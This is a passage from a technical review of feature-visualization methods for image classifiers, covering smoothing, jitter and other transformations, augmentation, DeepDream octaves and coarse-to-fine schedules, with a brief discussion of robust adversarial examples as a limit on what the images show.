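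Nguyen and colleagues found that TV alone gave fairly good visualizations, and that adding jitter, a small random shift at each step, did not visibly improve them. Judging by eye, they considered the images better than those of Simonyan and colleagues or Yosinski and colleagues, but they did not publish the preliminary experiments behind this judgement. They compared images for the classes that earlier papers had illustrated, rather than choosing classes by how well their own images turned out. They also found that a Gaussian blur worked just as well as TV, which preserves edges, if the blur's width shrank during the run and jitter was added.

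All these versions still had the unnatural colours and repeated fragments of earlier methods. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels acts over only a few pixels, so it has little direct influence on whether a head belongs to a body. In Nguyen and colleagues' preliminary experiments, very strong smoothing did tend to give a single, centred object, but a blurry one.

### Smoothing the gradient instead

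A filter can also act on the gradient before it reaches the image. The two updates look similar:

x ← r(x + ηg) smooths the image,

x ← x + η r(g) smooths the gradient g.

The first repeatedly removes fine detail already in the image, while the second only slows the growth of new detail. The table shows how strong three patterns become after 100 steps if the gradient is equally strong for each and never changes. The blur is one pixel wide and acts at every step. Strength is given as a multiple of the amount that one unsmoothed step adds.

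| Length of one cycle | No smoothing | Gradient blurred | Image blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 100 | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| 4 pixels | 100 | 29 | 0.4 |
| 16 pixels | 100 | 93 | 12.5 |

After 1,000 steps, the numbers for no smoothing and for the blurred gradient would be ten times as large. The numbers for the blurred image would stay the same, because by then the blur removes as much as each step adds.

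Blurring the image changes which image the search ends on. The search stops when the blur cancels the gradient step, where the gradient is generally not zero, so the final image is not a maximum of the activation. Blurring the gradient is a form of preconditioning. It does not move the maxima, because a Gaussian blur multiplies every frequency by a positive number, so the blurred gradient is zero only where the original is. In a run of limited length, however, the two methods can give nearly the same result. A gradient blur three pixels wide multiplies a pattern that repeats every two pixels by about 10⁻²⁰, so in practice the search cannot build that pattern.

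Most searches start from random noise, and blurring the image gradually erases it. Blurring the gradient leaves the noise in place unless the unit responds to it, so a search that uses this method should start from a nearly uniform image.

The literature has sometimes confused blurring the image with blurring the gradient. A table in *Feature Visualization* credits Øygard's 2015 work with introducing gradient blurring, but the evidence from Øygard and Tyka points to image blurring. *Peeking inside Convnets* describes blurring between iterations, equates this with a smoothness prior and calls the technique much the same as the one in Øygard's earlier post. Early in 2016, Tyka named Øygard and Kyle McDonald among the first to use filters such as Gaussian blurs as image regularizers. The code for Øygard's mixtures of classes, such as the gorilla with a French horn in *Drawing with GoogLeNet*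 (2015), takes a gradient step, clips the pixel values and then blurs the image. According to the project's page, *DeepDraw*, the code builds on Google's DeepDream code and on changes by McDonald.

Mordvintsev's *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, a programming notebook from 2016, makes the case for working on the gradient. A smoothness prior suppresses high frequencies so that the lower ones can catch up, which takes many iterations. Mordvintsev proposed boosting the low frequencies of the gradient directly, with a method called Laplacian pyramid gradient normalization:

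1. Blur the gradient slightly and keep every second pixel in each direction, which gives a half-size version.
2. Enlarge this version again and subtract it from the original. The remainder is the finest band of detail.
3. Repeat on the half-size version until there are four bands of detail and a small, coarse remainder.
4. Divide each of the five parts by its own root-mean-square value, so that all have the same strength.
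5. Enlarge and add the parts to get a full-size gradient, and use it for the next step.

If the finest band starts out a hundred times as strong as the coarsest part, the two become equally strong. The notebook's example produced a smooth image with ten steps at each of three image sizes.

Unlike a fixed blur, this method rescales each band by an amount that depends on the current gradient. *Feature Visualization* compares it to an adaptive learning rate. The rescaling gives a band that barely affects the unit's activation the same strength as one that affects it a great deal, so broad patches of colour in the image may reflect a very weak effect. The steps also don't shrink as the search approaches a maximum, so the image can keep changing for as long as the loop runs.

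### Use in 2025 and 2026

Smoothness penalties are still used, mostly as one of several constraints. Like *SALVE*, *VITAL* (2025) combines TV and squared-norm penalties. It uses them as auxiliary terms to reduce noise and small artifacts in visualizations of ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* adds its squared-difference penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to a search that already represents the image by its frequencies.

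Miao and Matveev relied on TV more heavily. They trained two classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten categories, and visualized the classes with a TV penalty. The VGG-16 images showed aeroplane wings, antlers and cat ears. The ResNet-18 images looked blurrier, which Miao and Matveev took as a sign that ResNet-18 captures more detailed and abstract features. The penalty could also explain the blur, because a given TV weight smooths more when the activation gradients are small, and gradient sizes differ between networks. Attributing the blur to the network would require varying the weight for both classifiers.

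The best recent evidence on when smoothing helps comes from *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, a study of an image generator. The researchers tuned the constraints separately for individual channels and for sparse-autoencoder features, judging images of the first 30 of each by eye. A mild TV penalty and a gradient blur that weakened during the run improved the channel images. The autoencoder features were "hypersensitive to smoothing", and their final settings used neither. Dividing the gradient's frequency components by their frequency helped or made no difference in nearly every comparison, and the researchers kept it for both. A smoothing strength that suits one kind of unit can therefore be wrong for another, even in the same layer of the same network. Smoothing alone did not make these images legible. The searches had to start from images that the generator had made with the chosen channel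 or feature amplified, or they collapsed into high-frequency noise.

Smoothing also works less well on deeper networks. When Øygard blurred the image during the search, many units of VGG-S gave clear pictures, but the pictures were much harder to interpret for VGG-16 and looked more unreal for GoogLeNet. Øygard suspected that each layer discards details such as pose, and that the search has to fill them in again layer by layer, with errors that add up. *Sparks of Explainability* likewise reports that earlier methods, including frequency penalties, gave poor results on networks newer than the VGG family.

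## Shifting, rotating and scaling the image during optimization

Smoothing weakens fine detail whether or not the unit detects it. Random transformations are more selective, because a pattern keeps getting stronger mainly if it still excites the unit after a slight shift, rotation or rescaling. *Feature Visualization* calls this approach transformation robustness and credits Mordvintsev and colleagues with introducing its simplest form, jitter, in 2015.

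The search maximizes

E_T[a(T(x))],

the average activation over the transformations T. Computing it exactly would take one pass through the network per transformation at every step, whereas a single fresh draw takes only one.

### One step of the search

Suppose the search draws a shift of three pixels to the right. The step then goes as follows:

1. Copy the image and shift the copy three pixels to the right.
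2. Pass the copy through the network and read off the unit's activation.
3. Backpropagate to get the gradient for the copy, and move that gradient three pixels back to the left, so that the value for column 13 of the copy goes to column 10 of the original.
4. Add η times the realigned gradient to the original image.

Rotation and scaling work the same way, except that a pixel of the copy usually falls between pixels of the original, so its value is a weighted average of theirs. If the weights are 70% for one pixel and 30% for another, its gradient goes back to them in the same proportions.

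A shift also leaves a strip without pixels along one side. *SALVE* adds a 16-pixel border of constant value 0.5 around the image before shifting it by up to 8 pixels. Nguyen and colleagues optimized a 272 × 272 pixel canvas and showed the network a random 227 × 227 window of it at each step. Pixels in the middle of the canvas lie in every window, but a corner pixel lies in only one of the 2,116 possible windows, so it hardly changes from its starting value. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) optimizes a 336 × 336 canvas but keeps only the central 224 × 224 pixels at the end. Because it shifts the window by up to 56 pixels, even the corners of the part it keeps lie in about a quarter of the windows.

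### Why jitter suppresses noise

For a linear unit at a fixed position, a(x) = w·x, shifting the image one way has the same effect as shifting the filter w the other way. The average activation over all shifts is therefore w̄·x, where w̄ is the average of the shifted filters.

Take horizontal shifts of 0, 1, 2 or 3 pixels, all equally likely, and a filter that contains stripes repeating every 2 pixels. Two of the four shifts leave the stripes where they were and the other two swap light and dark, so the stripes cancel in w̄. In general, averaging over n neighbouring shifts multiplies a wave of f cycles per pixel by

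|sin(πfn) / (n sin(πf))|.

For a linear unit, jitter with n = 4 shifts amounts to blurring the gradient with four equal weights. This removes patterns that repeat every 2 or 4 pixels, while an 8-pixel pattern keeps 65% of its strength and a 16-pixel pattern keeps 91%. With three shifts, 2-pixel stripes would keep a third of their strength.

A real run only approximates the average over shifts. Each step adds the 2-pixel stripes with a random sign, so after 100 steps they are typically 10 times as strong as after one step. The 16-pixel pattern becomes about 91 times as strong, and without jitter both would become 100 times as strong. Averaging the gradient over 32 shifts at every step would reduce the factor for the stripes from 10 to about 1.8, but it would require 32 times as many passes through the network.

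Because deep units are nonlinear, jitter can act on them quite differently from a blur. Many respond about equally when a pattern moves by a few pixels, partly because pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring responses. For example, a unit might output the larger of two responses from the same stripe filter at adjacent positions. One position always matches the stripes, so the unit responds fully at every shift and jitter does not suppress the stripes. A blur or a TV penalty would still weaken them. Jitter therefore removes fine patterns when the unit's response depends on their exact position, but can preserve sharp edges and fine texture when it doesn't.

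### Channels and the sampling grid

The derivation above assumes a single neuron at a fixed position. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* instead maximize a whole channel, which combines one filter's responses at many positions. If the channel applies its filter at every pixel, shifting the image moves the responses but leaves their total unchanged except for effects at the edges, so jitter does almost nothing.

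Most channels, however, sample the image at intervals. A channel's stride is the distance in input pixels between its neighbouring neurons, and it grows from layer to layer as the network shrinks its grids. Shifting the image by a whole stride again changes only the edges, but a smaller shift changes which pixels the grid falls on. Apart from the edges, averaging over every alignment of the grid gives the same result as evaluating the channel at every pixel.

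For example, suppose a channel has a stride of 2, a filter that matches 2-pixel stripes, and a ReLU. Without jitter, optimization can align the stripes with every sampled position, giving a response of 1 everywhere. After a one-pixel shift, the filter's output is −1 everywhere, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the average over both alignments is 0.5. A channel that matches 16-pixel waves averages about 0.3 with or without jitter, because its sampled positions fall on many different parts of each wave. Jitter removes the advantage the stripes get from perfect alignment, but it does not cancel them as it does for a linear neuron at a fixed position.

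The stride also makes the gradient uneven. A filter that is 3 pixels wide and moves 2 pixels at a time covers every other column of pixels twice and the columns between them once. In two dimensions, the coverage varies between one and four times, which produces a checkerboard in the gradient. Jitter moves the checkerboard around, so the coverage evens out across pixels over many steps. Mahendran and Vedaldi similarly describe jitter as counterbalancing the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers by interpolating between pixels during backpropagation.

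They tie the amount of jitter to the stride. The number of possible shifts in each direction is a quarter of the stride, rounded to the nearest whole number, and the shifts start at zero. For AlexNet, this gives:

| Layer | Stride in pixels | Possible shifts in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 4 | 0 (no jitter) |
| Second convolution | 8 | 0 to 1 |
| Third to fifth convolutions | 16 | 0 to 3 |
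| Class scores | 32 | 0 to 7 |

For a layer with a stride of 16, the rule gives shifts of 0 to 3 pixels along each axis, which cover only 16 of the 256 possible alignments of that layer's grid. The same shifts cover every alignment of the first layer's grid, which has a stride of 4. Mahendran and Vedaldi do not derive the rule, but it fits their view that the early layers cause the problem. Because they maximized single neurons rather than whole channels, jitter could suppress noise in their images both by averaging the filter and by moving the grid.

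### What rotation and scaling add

Unlike shifts, rotation and scaling change a pattern's orientation or size, so they can suppress patterns that jitter does not, even in a channel that samples every pixel. The effect is strongest for fine patterns. For example, if a filter of 20 × 20 pixels matches stripes that repeat every 2 pixels, rotating the image by 5° about the filter's centre moves the ends of the stripes by about 0.9 pixels, or nearly half a cycle, and the response drops to about 14% of its original value. If the stripes repeat every 16 pixels, the response stays at 98%. Enlarging the image by 5% instead leaves about 67% of the response for the 2-pixel stripes and 99% for the 16-pixel stripes.

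Rotation also shifts points in the image, and the shift grows with distance from the centre. A 5° rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by nearly 9 pixels. Shifts from scaling grow with distance in the same way. Used alone, rotation and scaling constrain the middle of the image less than its edges, which is a reason to combine them with jitter.

Part of the effect of these transformations is ordinary blurring. With linear interpolation, a new pixel halfway between two old ones takes their average. At that offset, stripes that repeat every 2 pixels turn uniform grey, a 4-pixel pattern keeps 71% of its contrast, and a 16-pixel pattern keeps 98%. A cleaner image after rotation therefore doesn't prove that the unit failed to respond to the rotated noise, because interpolation may have removed the noise before it reached the network. Shifting the image by half a pixel would be a useful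 control, since it involves the same interpolation without rotation.

The usual procedure transforms a copy of the image, so resampling doesn't blur the stored image. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) visualized networks that control simulated robot arms. Their pseudocode rescales, shifts and blurs the stored image at each of 20 steps, so the loss of sharpness accumulates. If every resampling fell halfway between pixels, 20 of them would leave 0.1% of a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels and 68% of one that repeats every 16, not counting what the gradient rebuilt between steps. Dai and colleagues found this combination the best of the weak regularizers they tried, but it did not fully remove the high-frequency patterns that they attribute to strided convolutions.

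### What the transformations can hide

Randomly rotating the image during optimization can give a misleading picture of a unit that is sensitive to orientation. Suppose a unit responds to stripes with strength e^(−φ²/200), where φ is the angle in degrees between the stripes and the unit's preferred orientation. Stripes that are 30° off produce only 1% of the maximum response. But if the image is rotated by random angles between −45° and 45°, many of the rotations bring these stripes close to the preferred orientation, and their average response is 93% of the average for correctly oriented stripes. The correct angle then has only a small advantage, so the finished image may show stripes at a wrong angle or at several angles.

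With rotations of at most 5°, the misaligned stripes reach less than 2% of the best average, so the problem practically disappears for this unit. A more narrowly tuned unit would need a smaller range. Similarly, if a unit detects dots of one particular width, a wide range of scalings can lead to dots that are too large or too small. *Feature Visualization* keeps rotations within 5° and scalings within 5%.

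Rotating or rescaling the finished image in small steps and recording the unit's activation at each step gives a tuning curve. A narrow peak means that the unit is selective for orientation or size. If the peak is away from the image's original orientation or size, the optimization did not find the one that activates the unit most.

### Does jitter make better images?

The published comparisons of jitter seem to disagree. Mahendran and Vedaldi visualized AlexNet's "tree frog" class with and without jitter, and found larger and crisper structures with it. Nguyen and colleagues, using a close variant of AlexNet, found that adding jitter to their TV minimization made no visible difference.

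The choice of smoothing could explain the difference. Mahendran and Vedaldi's β = 2 penalty softens edges, which jitter can then sharpen, while the TV minimization preserves edges and leaves less for jitter to improve. When Nguyen and colleagues used Gaussian blur, which also softens edges, they credited jitter with making the images sharper, which fits this explanation. But neither group varied the smoothing and the jitter systematically, and both judged the images by eye. *Feature Visualization* gives a more favorable assessment than either group, reporting that even a small amount of transformation robustness is very effective, especially together with a constraint on high frequencies.

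Nguyen and colleagues' images still had unnatural colours and repeated fragments, which is unsurprising because a shift moves the whole image at once. Shifting does not change the colours, and a second ostrich head excites the ostrich unit as much after the shift as before it.

### Robust images that look like something else

Research on adversarial examples offers a stricter test of what robustness can guarantee. Adversarial examples often stop working after minor transformations, which suggests that random transformations should keep a search away from them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that this protection is incomplete. Their method, expectation over transformation, starts from an image x of one thing and looks for an altered image x′ that a classifier takes for another. With y as the wrong class, it maximizes

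E_T[log p(y|T(x′)) − λ d(T(x′), T(x))],

where d measures how different the two images look, as a distance in a colour space designed to match human perception. The first term is the objective of transformation robustness, applied to the log probability of a class. As in activation maximization, the search draws new transformations at each step and carries the gradient back through them.

Athalye and colleagues (2018) optimized changes to 1,000 ImageNet photographs under random transformations, so that InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, would assign each photograph to a randomly chosen wrong class. The transformations included rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and added noise. Under 1,000 new random transformations of each altered photograph, the classifier chose the intended wrong class 96.4% of the time on average, and a correct one 0.9% of the time. They also optimized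 the colours on the surface of a three-dimensional object, treating its rendering as a transformation. InceptionV3 classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints, although it still looked like a turtle.

An image can therefore excite a unit strongly under a wide range of transformations without showing what a person would expect the unit to detect. However, Athalye and colleagues searched for such images using the distance term, which activation maximization lacks. They proved that robust adversarial images exist, but didn't show that a search from random noise usually ends at one. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger alteration. For example, an image needs less change to be robust to rotations of up to 30° than to rotation, shifts and rescaling together. Although transformations cannot make the result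 natural, they make it harder to excite the unit with faint patterns.

### Augmentation as the main regularizer

Classifier training commonly uses random changes to images, called augmentations, to make a network tolerate irrelevant differences. In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) built a method for visualizing classes almost entirely from augmentations. They objected that penalties such as TV need careful tuning for each network, and looked for a single group of settings that would work for every network.

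To jitter they added ColorShift, which multiplies each colour channel of the image by a random factor between about 0.37 and 2.7 and then shifts its values by a random amount between −1 and 1. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the method works like this:

1. Start with 28 × 28 pixels of random noise.
2. Enlarge the image and surround it with a border of new noise, so that it measures 56 × 56.
3. For 400 steps, draw a random shift, make up to 32 copies of the shifted image with different ColorShifts, and follow the gradient of the class's average log probability over the copies.
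4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, adding 28 pixels to the width and height each time, until the image reaches full size after seven rounds.

The growing image encourages a single, centred object, and the augmentations take the place of the penalties.

ColorShift must work differently from jitter. Its random factor averages about 1.18 and its random offset averages zero, so for a linear unit it multiplies the average activation by about 1.18 and leaves the best pattern unchanged, including its noise. Any benefit therefore comes from the network's nonlinearity. Ghiasi and colleagues conjecture that unnatural colours force the search to include meaningful structure, because realistic colours alone no longer produce a high score. They did not test this explanation separately.

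Ghiasi and colleagues tested whether ColorShift makes tuning unnecessary. Without ColorShift, a low TV weight gave noisy images and a high one gave blurry images. With it, the weight hardly mattered, and the search succeeded even with no TV penalty. However, they ran this test on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, and Engstrom and colleagues had found that such networks give recognizable images even without a regularizer. Ghiasi and colleagues' results on ordinary networks are more relevant. With identical settings, they produced recognizable images for dozens of these networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers (which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them) and networks of simple fully connected layers.

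They also made one image for each ImageNet class and asked other classifiers to name the class, comparing their method with a search that used squared-norm and TV penalties. For a vision transformer, ViT B-32, the other classifiers were right 77.0% of the time with augmentation and 35.2% with penalties. For ResMLP 36, one of the fully connected networks, the figures were 49.2% and 51.3%. Most classifiers still did better on the augmented images from ResMLP, but a few did so much better on the images made with penalties that the averages were nearly equal.

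The same group later applied the approach to hidden units in 38 transformer models. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) used jitter, ColorShift and random noise on every pixel, averaged over several draws. Noise, like ColorShift, has no effect on a linear unit on average, but in a deep network it can mask patterns that are much fainter than the noise. They also restored a TV penalty, and obtained clear images for units in the feed-forward layers, where the network processes each patch separately. The same methods failed for the keys, queries and values, which control how patches exchange information; adversarial-looking, high-frequency patterns dominated those images. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that these parts pack many concepts into too few numbers. If so, no amount of augmentation would produce a clear image for each of them.

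### Successors for models of images and text

Recent work applies augmentation to models such as CLIP, which maps images and captions to vectors that are similar when the image and caption match. The optimization adjusts an image to make its vector as similar as possible to that of a chosen text. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) justifies augmentation by arguing that if an image matches a text, its augmented versions must match it too. This holds for small shifts but not for every text and transformation. For example, an image that matches "a red car" may stop matching after a large change of colour. The paper's method combines random shifts, rotations and rescalings with colour changes and noise, and keeps a TV penalty.

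Fort and Whitaker use only two augmentations, shifts and pixel noise, and build the image as a sum of layers from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels. They call both augmentations "crucial" but report that neither the augmentations nor the layers are enough alone. In their published example, optimizing the pixels directly gives an adversarial pattern. Adding augmentations and averaging over three CLIP models gives some structure, but a coherent picture appears only when the layers are added too. One example is weak evidence, but it agrees with the usual practice of combining transformations with another constraint on high frequencies.

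*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) makes a similar comparison between models. For ordinary CLIP, direct optimization produced mainly noise, while optimizing many augmented copies together produced meaningful images. CLIP models trained to resist adversarial examples gave clearly better images under the same procedure. The paper also raises an objection that applies to every method in this section, which is that the search maximizes an average over augmented copies rather than the value the model computes for a single image. Mahendran and Vedaldi had already met this mismatch when reconstructing photographs from a network's activations, and they switched jitter off for the last 50 steps, which slightly reduced the reconstruction error. They left jitter on for activation maximization because switching it off made no visible difference. Reporting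 both a(x) and the average of a(T(x)) for a finished image would show how much they differ.

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, used Fort and Whitaker's method to study Gemma 3, a Google model that processes both text and images. For a word such as "Jupiter", they searched for an image whose internal representation at a given layer was similar to the word's. During the search, they shifted the image by up to 56 pixels and added random noise. They then asked GPT-5 to name what each image showed. Given the category, it recognized about half of the animals in images made for the first layer. Without the category, only the animal images were reliably recognizable.

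Wybitul and colleagues treat these results as a lower bound on how well the text and image representations match. A recognizable image is evidence of a match, but the search may fail to produce one even when the representations do match. They add that their regularization may sometimes be too restrictive and miss real matches that do not take the form it favours.

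## Working from coarse to fine, and the DeepDream procedure

Random shifts and smoothness penalties do little to arrange the parts of an object into a whole, and the order of the search has more influence. A search that starts with a small or heavily blurred image has to find large shapes first and can add detail later.

### Why the order acts as a prior

Gradient ascent improves the image it already has, so it tends to end at a local maximum near its starting point. An 81 × 81 pixel image contains 13% as many numbers as a 224 × 224 one. Its finest possible pattern repeats every 2 pixels, or every 5.5 pixels once the image is enlarged to 224 × 224. Gradient ascent at the small size must therefore raise the activation with fairly broad shapes, and gradient ascent at full size then starts from those shapes instead of from noise.

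Working from coarse to fine acts as a prior because a search of limited length keeps much of what it has already built. With unlimited steps, the search could in principle replace every large shape it started with. The objective at full size is the same as in an ordinary search, so the order adds nothing to log p(x).

Changing the image size also changes how large the patterns are relative to the picture, because a network's filters have a fixed size in pixels. Suppose a channel responds to eyes 40 pixels wide. In an 81-pixel image, such an eye spans about half the picture, and enlarging the image to 224 pixels makes the eye about 111 pixels wide. The same channel then adds new eyes 40 pixels wide at full size. The *DeepDream* tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists noise, low resolution and patterns of uniform size as faults of optimizing at only one image size.

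However, the enlarged eye is nearly three times as wide as the eyes the channel responds to, so it may no longer excite the channel at all. The size of a pattern in the finished image is therefore poor evidence of the size the unit responds to most strongly.

### The June 2015 post

In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described two uses of gradient ascent on images. One was to picture a class, such as "banana", starting from random noise. This did not work very well until they added a prior favouring images with statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. They gave no formula for this prior. *Feature Visualization* mentions that they explored Gaussian mixture models, which describe data as a blend of several bell-shaped distributions, as priors for classes.

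Mordvintsev and colleagues' best-known example is the "dumbbell" class. The four images they published showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They concluded that the network had not fully separated the dumbbell from the person lifting it, and suggested that it might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm.

A preference for correlated neighbours doesn't specify arms, so the arms in the dumbbell images are good evidence of something the network learned. They suggest that arm-like shapes raise the dumbbell score, but not that the network needs an arm to recognize a dumbbell, because maximization adds anything that raises the score, even slightly. If the heavy ends of a dumbbell added 20 to the score and an arm added 2, drawing the arm would still increase the score. Testing the network on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor would show whether it needs the arm, and counting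 how many training photographs of dumbbells include arms would test the suggested cause.

The other use starts from a photograph and exaggerates what a chosen layer detects in it. Lower layers tended to add strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers added complex features or whole objects. If part of a cloud slightly resembled a bird, each step strengthened the resemblance, which strengthened the layer's response, until a detailed bird appeared. Mordvintsev and colleagues used this to get a qualitative sense of how abstract a layer's features are. The procedure does not isolate any one unit, because many channels change the picture together.

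In *Sensory Optimization* (2019), feature visualization maximizes a class probability, while DeepDream maximizes the squared activation of a layer. The choice of starting image is separate from the objective. In his later notebook, *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, Mordvintsev also maximizes a single channel starting from a photograph, and the 2015 post includes layer images that started from noise.

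### One step of the DeepDream code

Two weeks after the first post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *DeepDream*, released their code for processing photographs. The notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, uses GoogLeNet and maximizes the norm of a layer's activations. Each step works as follows:

1. Shift the image by a random whole number of pixels from −32 to 32 along each axis. Pixels that leave one side re-enter on the opposite side.
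2. Pass the image through the network as far as the chosen layer.
3. Backpropagate, using the layer's own activations as the starting gradient, to get the gradient g for every pixel value.
4. Add 1.5 × g / mean(|g|) to the image.
5. Undo the shift.
6. Clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 255, allowing for the mean colour that the network's input leaves out.

The activations can serve as the starting gradient because the derivative of ½a² is a. Using the norm or its square instead would give a gradient in the same direction, and step 4 removes any difference in length. Each neuron's weight in the backward pass is proportional to its activation, so a neuron with activation 10 has ten times the weight of one with activation 1. Features that the layer does not detect anywhere in the image have zero activation and therefore no direct influence on the step.

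The shift reduces noise that depends on exact pixel positions. It wraps around, so it leaves no empty strip, but it puts the top of the photograph next to the bottom. Sky may then meet ground along a false edge that the layer can respond to.

Dividing by the mean absolute gradient makes pixel values change by an average of 1.5 levels out of 255 at each step, before clipping. A gradient a thousand times weaker produces the same step, so there is no need to find a new step size for every layer and network. *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* gives this reason for using a similar normalization. However, a vivid picture can come from a layer or unit that hardly responds, so the activation has to be reported separately.

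The average can also hide large changes in individual values. If 1% of the pixel values had equally strong gradients and the rest had none, each of those values would move by 150 levels in one step. Dividing by the standard deviation instead, as the later notebook does for single channels, would reduce this to about 15 with the same multiplier. In the 2015 code, clipping at least keeps the resulting values within the valid range.

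### How detail passes between octaves

The code runs ten steps at each of four image sizes, called octaves, with a ratio of 1.4 between neighbouring sizes. For a 224-pixel image, the widths are:

| Octave | Width in pixels | Width there of a pattern that ends up 100 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 36 |
| 2 | 114 | 51 |
| 3 | 160 | 71 |
| 4 | 224 | 100 |

Exact division would make the smallest width 81.6, or about 82, but the code rounds after each reduction. It also resizes the network's input to match each octave, which is possible because convolutional layers can process images of any size.

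The code carries only the search's changes from one octave to the next. After ten steps, it subtracts the small photograph from the result, enlarges the difference by linear interpolation, and adds it to a larger version of the original photograph. For example, if a pixel had the value 100 in the small photograph and 120 after the search, the difference is +20. If the matching pixel in the larger version has the value 104, the next octave starts there at about 124. The photograph stays sharp because interpolation softens only the added detail.

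*DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* gets the same result with a different procedure. It separates the photograph into a small version and the fine detail lost at each reduction, then adds this detail back after each enlargement. The results match because, with linear resizing, resizing a sum of images is the same as resizing each image and then adding them. When the search starts from noise, there is no photograph to preserve, so the notebook enlarges the whole image.

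Octaves alone do not eliminate noise. Enlarging the image stretches and softens the old noise, but the optimization steps at the new size can add fresh noise at the finest scale. The TensorFlow tutorial says that octaves address noise, but *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* reports that its multiscale images still contained mostly high frequencies, and then normalizes the gradient's frequency bands.

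### The starting photograph as a prior

The influence of the starting image is exact for a linear unit, a(x) = w·x. After t steps of size η from a photograph x₀, the image is x₀ + tηw. The same image maximizes

w·x − ‖x − x₀‖²/(2tη).

Stopping after t steps is therefore equivalent to adding a squared-norm penalty centred on the photograph. In probabilistic terms, the penalty is a Gaussian prior with mean x₀ and variance tη for each pixel value, so more steps make the prior weaker. In the DeepDream code, pixel values can move by an average of at most 15 levels in an octave, or roughly 60 over all four, which helps explain why the photograph usually remains recognizable.

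In a deep network, the photograph also affects which local maximum the search approaches. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared in leaves. They attributed the many animals in other images to the network's training data, which was mostly pictures of animals. A tower on a horizon therefore reflects the photograph as well as the layer, and reading it as the layer's preferred pattern would be a mistake.

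In 2016, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tested how the starting image affects the result by visualizing the "ostrich" class from different training photographs. A close view of an ostrich's head against the sky led to large heads against a blue sky, and a distant view led to ostriches on a grassy plain. The details changed, including the number of birds. When they started from blends of two photographs, the search often produced one type of picture or the other rather than a mixture.

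The starting image did not always determine the outcome. Searches that started from photographs of stuffed or cut-open peppers produced whole peppers. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that whole peppers might have a larger basin of attraction, the set of starting images from which a search reaches the same result. One hidden unit gave an image resembling a turtle with goggles even when the search started from averaged photographs of human faces or cars. It is useful to run the same search from several unlike images, because content that appears every time is more likely to come from the unit.

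The averaged photographs that gave Nguyen and colleagues better colours also supplied context. For "milk can", the average included a blurry brown surface, which the search turned into a table with a can on it. Without the average as a starting image, their centre-biased method, described below, produced a can with no relevant setting. The table makes the picture more complete, but it is weaker evidence about the unit than the can is, because the starting image already contained the brown surface.

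Starting from a blank image avoids suggesting content, but it can leave the search with no gradient because many ReLU units output zero. *Peeking inside Convnets* describes how Øygard solved this by replacing the ReLUs with leaky ReLUs, which let a small part of a negative signal through. The replacement did not seem to affect the network's predictions much.

The DeepDream notebook can also gradually remove the photograph's influence. It processes the image, enlarges the central 95% to full size, and repeats this 100 times. By the end, the frame covers 0.6% of the original width, or about 6 pixels of the 1,024-pixel example. The octaves, shifts and zoom also affect images made this way from noise, although Mordvintsev and colleagues described such images as purely the result of the network.

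### Narrowing the blur during the run

Øygard worked from coarse to fine by starting with a wide blur and narrowing it as the search went on. The notebook *deepdraw mixing classes* begins with nearly white noise on a 350 × 350 canvas and shows the network a 224 × 224 window at each step. Its schedule for GoogLeNet has four stages:

| Stage | Canvas width in pixels | Steps per class | Blur width in pixels |
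|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 190 | 2.5 to 0.78 |
| 2 | 420 | 150 | 0.94 to 0.78 |
| 3 | 504 | 150 | 0.94 to 0.44 |
| 4 | 504 | 10 | 0.44 to 0.30 |

At the initial width, each blur leaves 0.04% of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels and 62% in one that repeats every 16. At the final width, it leaves 89% and 99%. Only broad shapes can therefore form at first, and fine detail becomes possible later. The first stage ends with a blur of 0.78 pixels. The canvas then grows by a factor of 1.2, so the second stage starts at 0.94 pixels to keep the blur the same relative to the picture.

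The schedule prevents the softness that a wide blur would leave in the final image. Nguyen and colleagues explained its success similarly, saying that strong smoothing helps the search find maxima with more global structure and that narrowing the blur limits its effect on the final image.

Narrowing the blur leaves the late steps with little protection against unwanted detail. At the final width, each blur removes only 37% of the contrast in a 2-pixel pattern, and the notebook runs just ten steps in that stage. When Øygard visualized hidden units of GoogLeNet with a narrowing blur, the centres of the images seemed to represent the units well, but the edges filled with random details. Øygard was unsure of the cause, and the weak blur at the end is only one possibility.

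The notebook also changes the objective during the run. In the first two stages it maximizes the network's main class output, and in the last two it uses auxiliary classifiers, which are extra outputs attached to earlier layers. The fine detail in the finished image therefore comes from different units than the large shapes. This makes the image less suitable for studying a single unit, though it may be harmless for art.

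### Favouring the centre

Repeated objects are hard to prevent because the gradient mixes two kinds of change. One strengthens the ostriches already in the image and the other starts new ones, and Nguyen and colleagues saw no way to separate them. Because very strong smoothing tends to give a single, centred object, they used it as the first stage of a method they called center-biased regularization:

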